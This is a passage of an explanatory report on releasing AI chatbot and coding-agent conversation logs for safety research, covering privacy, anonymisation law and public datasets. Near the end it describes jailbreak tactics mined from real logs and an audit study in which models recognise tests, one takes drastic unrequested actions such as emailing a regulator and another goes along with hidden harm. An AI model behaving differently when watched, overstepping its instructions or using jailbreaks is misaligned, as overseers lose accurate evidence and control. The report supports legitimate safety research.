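# Publishing AI Conversation Logs for Safety Research

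## What conversation logs are and who can read them

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude. It contains the text both sides wrote, anything the model did with outside tools, and metadata such as the time of the exchange and the user's rough location. AI companies keep enormous numbers of these logs. Safety researchers, who study how AI models fail and how people misuse them, want to read some of them because they show what a model did for a real person who was not testing it. But people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and disputes at work. Publishing a collection of logs gives researchers evidence that is hard to get elsewhere, but it also lets everyone else read the same conversations.

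### Inside a log

Take an invented case. On a Tuesday evening a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about damp in a bedroom. She pastes in the letter she sent last month, with her address at the top and the landlord's name under it. The model looks up the repair rules for her city and drafts a firmer letter. She then asks it to mention that her son has asthma, and it produces a second draft. On her screen there are two requests and two replies. The log has more in it:

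| Part of the log | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Text that the chatbot's operator put ahead of the conversation, out of her sight: today's date, the tone to take, a rule against posing as a lawyer |
| User turns | Her two requests, and the whole of the pasted letter |
| Tool calls | The model's search query, with the name of her city in it, and the pages that came back |
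| Model turns | Both drafts, each with the address and the landlord's name |
| Metadata | Time, language, model version, number of turns, country and region, a scrambled form of her internet address |

Her address now appears at least three times, so deleting it from her own message would not remove it from the log. The log also includes information about two people who never used the chatbot, the landlord and the boy.

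WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, includes the text of both sides. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists its metadata as the model, timestamp, number of turns, detected language, moderation results, country, state, hashed (scrambled) internet address and request header (the technical information a browser sends with each request). Companies may hold much more. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, mentions error logs, refusals, policy violations, and whether the user regenerated or flagged a reply.

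Nicholas was writing about chatbots, and his description of a log covers only messages, replies and metadata. It fits agentic use less well, where the model carries out multi-step work with tools, files or websites. For example, a programmer may type one sentence, and the model may then open forty files. Most of that log consists of tool calls, which quite possibly also contain most of its private material.

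A conversation log may not show why a user asked for something. Nicholas gives the example of a user who wants an email requesting an unpaid sum. The same text could be used for a phishing scam or for an awkward conversation with an associate about money. A researcher who counts misuse from logs is therefore partly guessing at motives.

### Why linked conversations reveal more

With the names and the address removed, the landlord letter describes a tenant with a damp flat and an asthmatic child, which fits thousands of people. But suppose two more conversations in the collection carry the same user number. In one, the user asks for help with an application for a nursing job, and in the other, about buses in a particular town. Together, the three conversations could identify the tenant, though none of them would alone. If the collection covers 100,000 people and 1 in 100 lives in that town,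 1,000 candidates remain. If 1 in 50 of those is a nurse, 20 remain, and if 1 in 20 of those has a child with asthma, one remains. This arithmetic treats the traits as independent, which is rarely exactly true.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, states in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. The board uses "record" to mean everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so three linked conversations form one record that is larger than any of the three.

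An account number can link one person's conversations, and so can a hashed internet address. Hashing runs the address through a formula that is hard to reverse and normally produces the same string each time, so the string hides the address but still links everything that came from it. A publisher can remove the link by deleting the string, but researchers then can't use the logs to follow one person's use over months. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, makes a similar distinction for the usage statistics it shares with outsiders. It considers combining several of its studies unlikely to identify anyone, since each uses a new random sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the company would revisit that judgement if it ever supported research that follows users over time.

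Working out who the nurse is would be re-identification. A reader can also learn things about her without identifying her, through attribute inference, which means guessing a trait, such as gender or country, from text that never states it. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* gives the example of a request for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, which may be enough for a system to class the user as having a health problem.

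### Who holds the logs

By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Logs from a company's live service, as opposed to tests or demonstration sites, are called production data, and the company decides who can read them.

Chatbot conversations are less private than they look. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined five providers of consumer chatbots. All five keep the ability to have people read conversations for safety, quality, abuse enforcement or support, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. Reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. Providers also share conversations with contractors and vendors, often for protective purposes such as safety audits, and Christakis found that they disclose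 too little about this for users to judge who may have access. Wang and Shafiq (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, note that chatbot providers also run analytics tools on their sites, along with session-replay tools that record what visitors do there. Users can also create a share link, a web address that lets others see a single conversation.

Companies use logs for several purposes, and training is the best known. A developer can fine-tune a model on recorded questions and answers, or train it on labels that record which of two replies people preferred. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) gives examples of both. Consent arrangements differ by company and product. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models.

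Another use of conversation logs is monitoring for misuse. When Anthropic's usage analysis finds a category of conversations that break its rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

Logs also help companies measure a model's safety before launch. Ordinary safety tests do not represent what users ask, and models can often recognise them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they developed at OpenAI to address both problems. They take the openings of conversations that people had with an earlier model and generate the next reply with the new one to estimate how often undesired behaviour will occur in real use. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had begun using the method. Outside researchers cannot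 run the same test on production data without the help of the company that built the model.

### What outsiders can see

Nicholas called this the "use case information gap". Outsiders could probe a model for harmful answers but could not find out which harms were occurring in practice. Two years later Anthropic described the situation in similar terms. A handful of companies hold the data on real use, and everyone else has either the analyses those companies choose to publish or public collections that lean toward casual use.

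Published analyses of AI conversations can be large, and some focus on a specific group of users. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that three company studies used samples of about 1 million conversations each for Anthropic and OpenAI and about 200,000 for Microsoft. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Outsiders have no way to check these analyses. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pooled seven existing datasets to get an independent view. The combined dataset has 24,521 conversations, about a fortieth of the Anthropic or OpenAI sample.

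Even a large set of transcripts may not represent ordinary customers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a version of WildChat with 1,039,785 transcripts, as many as the largest of those company studies, but they came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot.

Outsiders also cannot reconstruct missing logs by asking a model the same questions again, because chatbots give different answers to different people and change often. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that scholars therefore have no way to see what a chatbot told voters last spring unless somebody kept the log.

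Some researchers now collect conversations directly from users. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. The team analysed 3.4 million of these conversations and publishes only totals. The project is a second source of evidence on real use, but outsiders still cannot read a conversation to check how the team classified it.

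Whoever holds a collection can let others use it in different ways:

- **Open release** means publishing the conversation text so that anyone may download it. The publisher cannot take it back.
- **Gated release** means giving the text only to people who apply or accept an agreement. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations, works this way.
- **Aggregate access** means that researchers pose questions and receive counts or categories, and never the conversations.

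In the last of these, a researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and a language model answers it for every conversation in the sample. A language model used to grade or label text like this is called an LLM judge. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group with too few people. The damp-flat conversation might appear only as one of the conversations counted under "help with housing disputes". *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), part of Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, covered 249,834 Claude conversations this way. This gives users more privacy, but if the LLM judge mislabels a conversation, the researcher can't check the text to catch the mistake.

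### De-identified and anonymous

De-identifying a text means removing or replacing names, contact details and other direct identifiers. The text is anonymous only if nobody could still recognise someone in it. The nurse's three conversations are de-identified once her name and address are removed, but a colleague who knows about her son could still recognise her, so they are not anonymous.

Whether logs are anonymous matters legally, because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. Under the EDPB's draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can distinguish the person it relates to from others by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of doing so must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. Whether data is anonymous also depends on who has it. A hospital may be able to recognise a patient in a file when a neighbouring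 institute cannot. Anyone can download an open release, including the friends, employers and former partners of the people in it.

Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a collection covering a million people fails if even a few are recognisable. A dataset can also lose that status as matching techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.

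People often confuse "de-identified" with "anonymized", which is a much stronger claim. Williams and colleagues call the conversations they reuse "de-identified", while The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls the same conversations "anonymized". In its narrow sense, "de-identified" means only that someone removed the identifiers, but the EDPB wants organisations to avoid both words while individuals are still identifiable. The EDPB's text is a draft, open for comments until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may change.

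### Precision and recall

Publishers rely on software to find identifying details, and testers use software to try to re-identify people. Both kinds of software make mistakes, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the software finds.

Suppose 100 conversations in a set of 1,000 contain a person's full name. A name-finding program flags 120 conversations, and 90 of those contain one. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The researcher loses some harmless text to the 30 false alarms, perhaps the name of a character in a novel. The 10 conversations the program missed would be published with a person's name still in them. At the same rate, a collection of a million conversations would include 10,000 of these.

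For an attacker who needs to re-identify only one person, low precision matters but low recall hardly does. The EDPB, for example, does not count a method as effective if it correctly infers one employee's salary from a company dataset but leaves its user unable to tell which employee that is.

### The order of the decision

Someone who must decide whether to publish a collection, or judge a release already made, can take the questions in this order:

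1. What collections exist already, and would one of them do?
2. Which safety research needs real conversations, and which can manage with invented ones?
3. Do public logs, some of them from 2023, still predict how current models behave?
4. Did the users agree to publication, and does the law allow it?
5. Which identifying details must come out, and how much useful text goes with them?
6. After that, can a determined tester still identify anyone?
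7. Given the answers, should outsiders get open text, gated text or aggregate access?

Consent comes before the removal of identifying details for both a moral and a legal reason. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymising personal data counts as using it, so a company needs a legal basis before it starts.

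## The collections already released

A company or research group planning a release should first check whether an existing collection would meet its needs. Some researchers built public collections by offering a free chatbot and keeping the logs, some by running a website for comparing models, and others by gathering conversations that people had already put online. The method largely determines whose conversations a collection includes and what they are about.

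### Free access in exchange for logs

WildChat began with two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI software. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offered them free and without requiring an account. In exchange, users had to agree twice to the publication of their chats, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes. The first large release, WildChat-1M, covers April 2023 to spring 2024 and contains a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. *ReSURE* (2025) reports that it includes 68 languages and 204,736 users.

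WildChat has unusually rich metadata. Its logs include the user's state, country and hashed IP address, and the time of each reply to the second. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used these times to study whether the speed of an answer affects whether people keep chatting.

A second release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025. Despite its name, the public version contains 3,199,860 conversations. Ai2 removed another 1.54 million as toxic, about a third of the total, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), and keeps them in a separate version called WildChat-4.8M-Full. The public version covers 76 languages and several generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o1. Its licence, ODC-By, allows any use as long as the user credits the source.

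Even 3.2 million overstates how many people were chatting. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) noticed huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period. They traced these to people using the free chatbot as a programming interface, sending large numbers of prompts from one template to translate text or extract names from it. They therefore left data from September 2024 onward out of their main analysis. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that over 200,000 transcripts come from a single source, probably an online agent whose operator had found a free model to run it on.

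Removing repeated text can greatly shrink a dataset. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* started from the 3.2 million conversations, removed exact duplicates and everything already in WildChat-1M, and kept the English ones, which left 1,016,665. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word strings then cut the set to 247,830, so about three quarters of the new English conversations were largely repeats of one another.

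The hashed addresses also identify users only roughly. The 1.8 million users cited in published descriptions of WildChat-4.8M are a count of addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, for instance because they appeared in more than three countries. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The remaining addresses average 1.4 conversations each. So a researcher can follow only a small minority of WildChat's users over months, and can't be sure that each one is a single person.

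### Model-comparison sites

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a website where people tried out models from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model or to two side by side, either choosing the pair themselves or letting the site pick it at random and hide the names. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the service was free, needed no registration, and kept people interested by regularly publishing rankings of the models. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The collection has a million conversations with 25 models, in 154 languages, from 210,479 IP addresses.

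Few of those conversations are with the models that most people used. Nearly half, 490,712, are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that the same team had helped to build. Another 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 are with Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because researchers can give them to another model and generate new answers. This works for a user's opening message but less well later in a conversation, when the user is reacting to what Vicuna wrote.

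Each record contains the text, an identifier for the conversation, the model's name, the detected language and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as violence and hate. The record has no time, place or hashed address, so the metadata doesn't link conversations by the same person.

The team deliberately kept unsafe conversations. The moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. Of these, 33,968 involved sexual content and 863 involved self-harm. Zheng and colleagues expect the true number to be higher, because they found many harmful messages that the tool missed.

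The same site later produced the collection Arena-human-preference-140K from votes that visitors cast in 2025. *Worth the Wait?* uses data from the spring of 2026 supplied by another comparison site, compar:IA.

### Harvested share links

Share links let people assemble a collection without running a chatbot. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Others scraped first about 52,000 conversations and later about 90,000 through the site's programming interface before it closed, according to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, which describes one user's re-uploaded copy. Most of the text is in English and other Western languages. The makers of Vicuna trained their model on ShareGPT in early 2023. The collection survives as a set of copies, so two studies that name ShareGPT may have used different files.

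Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* by searching the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for web addresses that fit the pattern of a share link from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude. A program then opened each page in a browser, clicked to expand any hidden parts, and saved what it found. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages, from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for 0.7% (946 conversations). English makes up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%.

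ShareChat copies the page as readers saw it, so it preserves details that plain-text logs lose, including the sources cited, the code produced and the model's visible reasoning, where the platform shows them. The metadata varies by platform. Only ChatGPT and Grok pages give a time for each turn, and Perplexity pages show how often people viewed the conversation. The collection has changed since the ShareChat paper. The language-filtered version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) downloaded in August 2026 had 129,584 conversations.

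A third project, *sharetrawl*, includes ShareChat and adds to it every week. On September 9, 2026, it contained 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, and 31% of its links came from ShareChat's list. Its maintainers look for new links in web archives, databases of scanned websites, public code, WeChat articles, and forums such as Reddit and Hacker News. They approve each request for access by hand. Users must agree not to redistribute the data or try to identify anyone in it.

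Sharetrawl records include the original share link. About 63% of the conversations that the maintainers have scored for harm also have a note on how they found the link, and a record can point to the exact archive entry, file or public post. This lets researchers check a conversation against its source, but it could also lead to the account that posted the link.

| Collection | Dates | Conversations | Models or platforms | Metadata | Toxic text | Licence and access |
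|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini and o1 | Times, hashed address, state, country, model | 1.54 million conversations removed | ODC-By, open |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 25 models, mostly Vicuna | Model, language, moderation output | Kept | Gated by an agreement |
| ShareGPT | In use by early 2023 | About 90,000 | ChatGPT | – | – | Re-uploaded copies |
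| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | Differs by platform | Kept | CC BY-NC 4.0 (credit required, no commercial use) |
| sharetrawl | 2022 to September 2026, updated weekly | 244,484 | Those five plus Manus, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi | Share link, dates, topic, language, harm labels, often how the link was found | Kept, except child-safety material | CC BY-NC 4.0, access approved by hand |

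### Sessions with coding agents

The collections above contain little agentic use. Since 2025, researchers have been filling part of that gap with logs that some coding agents leave publicly visible on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who have installed Entire, a tool that records each session with a coding agent and stores the log alongside the code. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 GitHub repositories, with more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls by the agents, nearly nine per message. Eight agents appear in significant numbers, but Claude Code accounts for about 69% of sessions. The researchers include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and they use software to remove personal details and passwords from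 the text.

*AgentLogs* is much larger than SWE-chat, and the developers whose sessions it contains did not have to opt in. GitHub's cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers, and anyone can read its logs on a page of each public repository. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) copied these logs from repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". They collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. A session here is one run of the agent, so the 363,624 tasks are a fairer comparison with SWE-chat's 18,000 sessions, and that is still twenty times as many. Nearly all the runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent. The underlying model was a version of Claude in 56.4% of sessions and a version of GPT in 17.5%.

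Other collections are smaller or were released without their text. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gathered 14,789 sessions that developers had saved to public repositories with a tool called SpecStory. The sessions date back to September 2024. According to Richards and colleagues, TraceLab covers 4,265 conversations by 43 developers, but its publishers removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent's output. Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with GitHub Copilot and released only aggregate results.

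| Collection | Dates | Size | Agents | Text of prompts and tool calls | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | May 2025 to September 2026 | 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions | Almost all Copilot | Yes | CC BY 4.0 (credit required), open |
| SWE-chat | January to September 2026 | Almost 18,000 sessions | Eight, about 69% Claude Code | Yes, with personal details removed | Public, from repositories whose licences allow it |
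| SpecStory files | September 2024 to April 2026 | 14,789 sessions | Several | Yes | Public files on GitHub |
| TraceLab | Released by June 2026 | 4,265 conversations | Agents on developers' own machines | No | Released without the text |

A coding session leaves a result that a researcher can check, while in a chat log the user's last message is often the only clue to whether the answer was any good. AgentLogs links each session to the change the agent proposed, so researchers can see whether the project accepted it. SWE-chat records which lines of the final code came from the agent and which from the human.

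Failures are easier to find in AgentLogs than in SWE-chat. SWE-chat is built from public repositories, and a session usually never reaches one if the developer gives up on the agent and discards its work. An LLM judge gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if developers had abandoned 20% of all sessions, and each of those scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. AgentLogs includes sessions regardless of how they ended, which is probably its most important advantage for research on misbehaving agents.

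The people in AgentLogs are also much easier to identify than those in WildChat. The dataset keeps GitHub users' login names, and many developers work under their own names. Richards and colleagues left out profile details such as emails and biographies, but a reader can find the profile page from the login name. They argue that all of this was already public.

A large agent collection may contain few sessions that a study can rerun. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) began with 8,866 SWE-chat sessions and removed those with missing files, private dependencies or no real change to the code, along with developers who had fewer than three usable tasks. That left 206 sessions from 13 developers. All of these collections are also about programming, so they aren't useful for studying how agents book travel or handle a company's email.

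### Who and what is missing

None of these collections is a random sample of a product's users. WildChat's users had to find a chatbot on a site for developers, and Ai2 acknowledges that people in IT are overrepresented among them. Zheng and colleagues likewise acknowledge that most visitors to their own site were hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models. ShareChat contains conversations that people thought were worth showing to someone. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes it.

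Hicke and Tomlinson measured this bias by comparing WildChat's users with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that they resembled the most active Copilot users. By the end of the period studied, users asked the model to generate text in 55.3% of WildChat conversations and 11.6% of Copilot conversations. They looked up a simple fact in 16.6% and 49.2%, respectively. Some of that difference must come from Copilot being part of a search engine. Still, a researcher who used WildChat to estimate how often an average person gets a wrong fact from a chatbot would be using an unrepresentative sample.

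Public collections also include a lot of programming alongside the casual and creative use they are known for. Fiction is common enough in WildChat to support a study of its own. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 18.4% of WildChat's conversations, and programming was the largest theme in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Routine office work is probably more underrepresented than programming, because few employees would paste a client's contract into a chatbot that publishes its logs.

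The collections also differ from one another in ways that are hard to see. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from. It saw only the user's messages, without the placeholders that publishers insert for names and other redacted details. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. To test whether differences in topic explained this, the team compared pairs of collections using subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks and conversation lengths. Matching them this way lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

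These differences can change a study's results. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users actively test or extend an idea instead of just taking the answer. In conversations about code, they did so in 5.4% of user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 9.2% in WildChat and 15.2% in ShareChat. The highest rate is nearly three times the lowest, so a researcher who used only one collection could have been wrong about the others by that much. The collections differ in users, models and dates, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

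Most of the conversations are short. The median conversation has one turn in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and two in ShareChat, though ShareChat's average is 4.6. WildChat's average fell from about 2.5 turns in the first release to 1.6 in the second, which is consistent with the large number of automated prompts. Researchers who study problems that build up slowly, such as a model coming to agree with a user's delusion, have to search the small share of long conversations.

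The collections also contain little tool use. WildChat's users typed into a basic chat window on a third-party website, without ChatGPT's search, memory and file handling. ShareChat has more, with about half of its Perplexity conversations and 57% of its Grok conversations including the sources the model cited. But a shared page shows only what the company chose to display, so it may omit some tool calls or the system instructions.

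Safety researchers often want the text that publishers are most inclined to remove. Yan and colleagues compared toxicity across collections using OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 6.05% of user messages in the original WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. ShareChat's figure is probably low because people seldom publish a link to a conversation that makes them look bad. WildChat's may be high because its users were anonymous, which Ai2 thinks encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site requiring registration. WildChat's users were the least guarded, and its public version has also had the most text removed.

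The removal probably took out a lot of harmless text as well. Yan and colleagues report that a WildChat message counted as toxic if Detoxify, a program that rates text for abuse, scored it above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *sharetrawl* uses a threshold of 0.5 for the same kind of score. If Ai2 kept its original threshold for the second release, many of the 1.54 million missing conversations may contain little more than swearing or a violent scene in a story. But a polite request for help with a phishing email contains no insults or threats, so this kind of filter could easily miss it.

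*sharetrawl* looks for such cases with a broader set of labels. A cheaper model screens each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.8 grades the ones that might be harmful. This process flagged 14,998 conversations, or 6.15%. Most involve misinformation or deception, while 483 fall under cyber misuse and 326 under chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. To test the screening, the maintainers had Opus grade 2,000 conversations that the cheaper model had rejected, and it flagged one. The screening therefore misses little that Opus would have caught, but no human has checked whether Opus's labels are right.

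### How a collection ages

A dataset starts to go out of date as soon as collection stops. In December 2026, the newest conversations in the public WildChat are sixteen months old, and those in LMSYS-Chat-1M are more than three years old. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were considering quarterly releases, for which they would need sponsors, computing power and a steady flow of visitors. WildChat's chatbots were still collecting conversations in 2026, by then with a version of GPT-5, but outsiders can't use the logs that Ai2 has not yet published.

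Collections become dated as new models are released and as the user base changes. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. The user base as a whole changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A collection from 2023 therefore describes early adopters rather than today's user base, even if those early adopters still use chatbots in the same way.

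Data on coding agents can change within months. Between SWE-chat's first release in April 2026 and its second in September, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that remained in the finished project rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents may explain part of that rise, but the number of repositories more than tripled, so the two releases also cover a different set of developers.

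Weekly harvesting removes much of the delay. *sharetrawl* dates 104,778 of its conversations to 2026, more than to any earlier year, and includes products such as Manus and Kimi that the older collections lack. The 2026 count is probably too high, because when a platform does not reveal a conversation's date, the maintainers use the date they captured it, so some older conversations will appear new.

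Harvesting does not correct for self-selection, and it makes trends harder to interpret. Grok conversations make up 10% of ShareChat but 33% of *sharetrawl*, where they are flagged as harmful two and a half times as often as ChatGPT conversations. A researcher comparing the two collections could conclude that chatbots had become more harmful when the harvesters had only found more Grok links. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* attribute the higher rate of flagged conversations among their newer captures mainly to the mix of platforms.

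Frequent updates also make studies harder to repeat. When someone asks for a conversation to be removed, *sharetrawl* drops it from the next weekly version and deletes the earlier versions, so nobody can recover it from the repository. Another team may then be unable to download the exact data behind a published result, and the original researchers can't share their own copy because the terms forbid redistribution. A platform can also cut off the supply of links by closing the route harvesters use to reach them, as happened with ShareGPT.

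## Which safety research needs real conversations

The gaps and biases of the public collections matter only to research that relies on them. Without WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and the share-link collections, some studies would be impossible for outsiders, some would give weaker results, and others would hardly change.

This tests whether research depends on public collections, and some research needs real conversations but not public collections of them. For example, a psychiatrist who studies the chat histories of twenty patients can ask the patients for them, so her work could continue without any public dataset.

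### Research that would stop

Without public logs, most outsiders could no longer find out for themselves what people ask chatbots. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) searched 3.2 million WildChat conversations for questions about security and privacy. Removing toxic conversations, languages other than English and very long prompts left 1.7 million prompts. Of these, 14,727 were relevant, or fewer than 1 in 100.

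A language model could write 14,727 questions about passwords and tracking in an afternoon, and they would be good enough for testing how well chatbots answer. But the mix of topics would come from the model, so researchers would learn nothing about users from it. The study did not need much of each log, though. The team checked 171 relevant prompts from 100 conversations, and only 10 depended on the rest of the conversation. For this kind of question, users' messages without the replies would be nearly enough.

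Without published logs, outsiders would also lose their main way of estimating how often something happens in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that replaying the published WildChat logs gives a rough idea of how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave.

### Research that would get worse

Safety researchers build classifiers that label text as harmful or harmless. Zheng and colleagues built one from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took the top 1,000 messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in each of five categories, added 1,000 normal messages, and had GPT-4 explain why each message did or did not break the rules. They included 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on the combined data.

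The test set had 110 hand-labelled messages, most of them toxic ones that the moderation tool had missed. The team scored each model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Fine-tuning raised Vicuna's score from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. A newer version of OpenAI's tool scored 0.36, but that comparison is unfair because the team had picked messages that the previous version got wrong.

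Synthetic messages could probably have replaced much of the training data, but they would have been a poor substitute for the test set, because someone who invents hard cases has to guess where the filter is weak. The test set came from real messages that a working filter had let through.

The team also built a small benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training. They chose five attempts from conversations with each of ten models and gave all 50 to other models. The moderation tool flagged Alpaca-13B's replies as harmful for 74% of the prompts, compared with 34% for GPT-4 and 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Real jailbreaks are useful because users have already put effort into finding ones that work. But they become outdated quickly, since developers can train their models against any published list.

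A few real conversations can shape a mostly synthetic dataset. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an open moderation tool trained on 86,759 items. Only 1,888 of these, about 2%, were prompts taken directly from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. But the team also searched both collections for harmful requests, had GPT-4 identify the jailbreak tactics in them, and rewrote invented requests using two to seven of these tactics at a time. The paper's counts for items made this way add up to 40,356, almost half the total.

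Other open tools at the time did reasonably well on direct harmful requests but struggled with jailbreaks. When Rao and colleagues put their tool in front of a chat model, jailbreaks succeeded 2.4% of the time instead of 79.8%. If they had invented the jailbreak tactics themselves or asked a model for some, they would probably have missed tricks that thousands of users had found by trial and error.

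A newer Microsoft project trained detectors only on synthetic text and used real conversations to check the result. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or posing as a substitute for human company. They trained these on 47,062 chatbot replies to machine-written prompts. In the best version, a lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies and an LLM judge confirms them. This version reached 86% precision and 76% recall on replies that a person had labelled, so synthetic training can evidently work.

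WildChat gave Akpinar and colleagues a realistic estimate of running costs. Their cheap classifier saved 73% of the judge's work on the synthetic test set but 97.1% on 10,066 WildChat replies, because the behaviours are much rarer in ordinary chats. The team had left role-play out of the training data, and excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika, which users had posted on Reddit, exposed this gap. The judge flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming to have a body, and 77.1% of those contained actions narrated between asterisks. It is still unclear whether the judge was right to count these as claims or mistook fiction for them. The team might not have noticed this question without the real excerpts.

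Real conversations also give researchers something to compare their tests with. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This is a problem for Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools, while the model under test responds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models one Petri transcript and one real transcript at a time and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%.

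The team then had the auditing model draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. This raised the rates to 26% and 6% and changed which misbehaviour the audits found. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 got its worst scores for taking drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact. The realistic audits never combined all three. Sonnet 4.6 scored worse in the realistic audits, where it went along with harm hidden in routine work after refusing blunter versions of the same requests.

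The study needed only 40 real transcripts. Twenty came from WildChat, and fellows of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a research group, supplied the other 20 from their work with Claude Code. Synthetic transcripts would have defeated the purpose. The team could have asked more volunteers instead of using WildChat, but would then have lost a common basis for comparison with an earlier study that used the same 20 WildChat conversations. WildChat is not ideal for this comparison, because its conversations are plain chats while many audits involve tools. A model that distinguishes the two may partly be recognising a different kind of task.

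### Research that would hardly change

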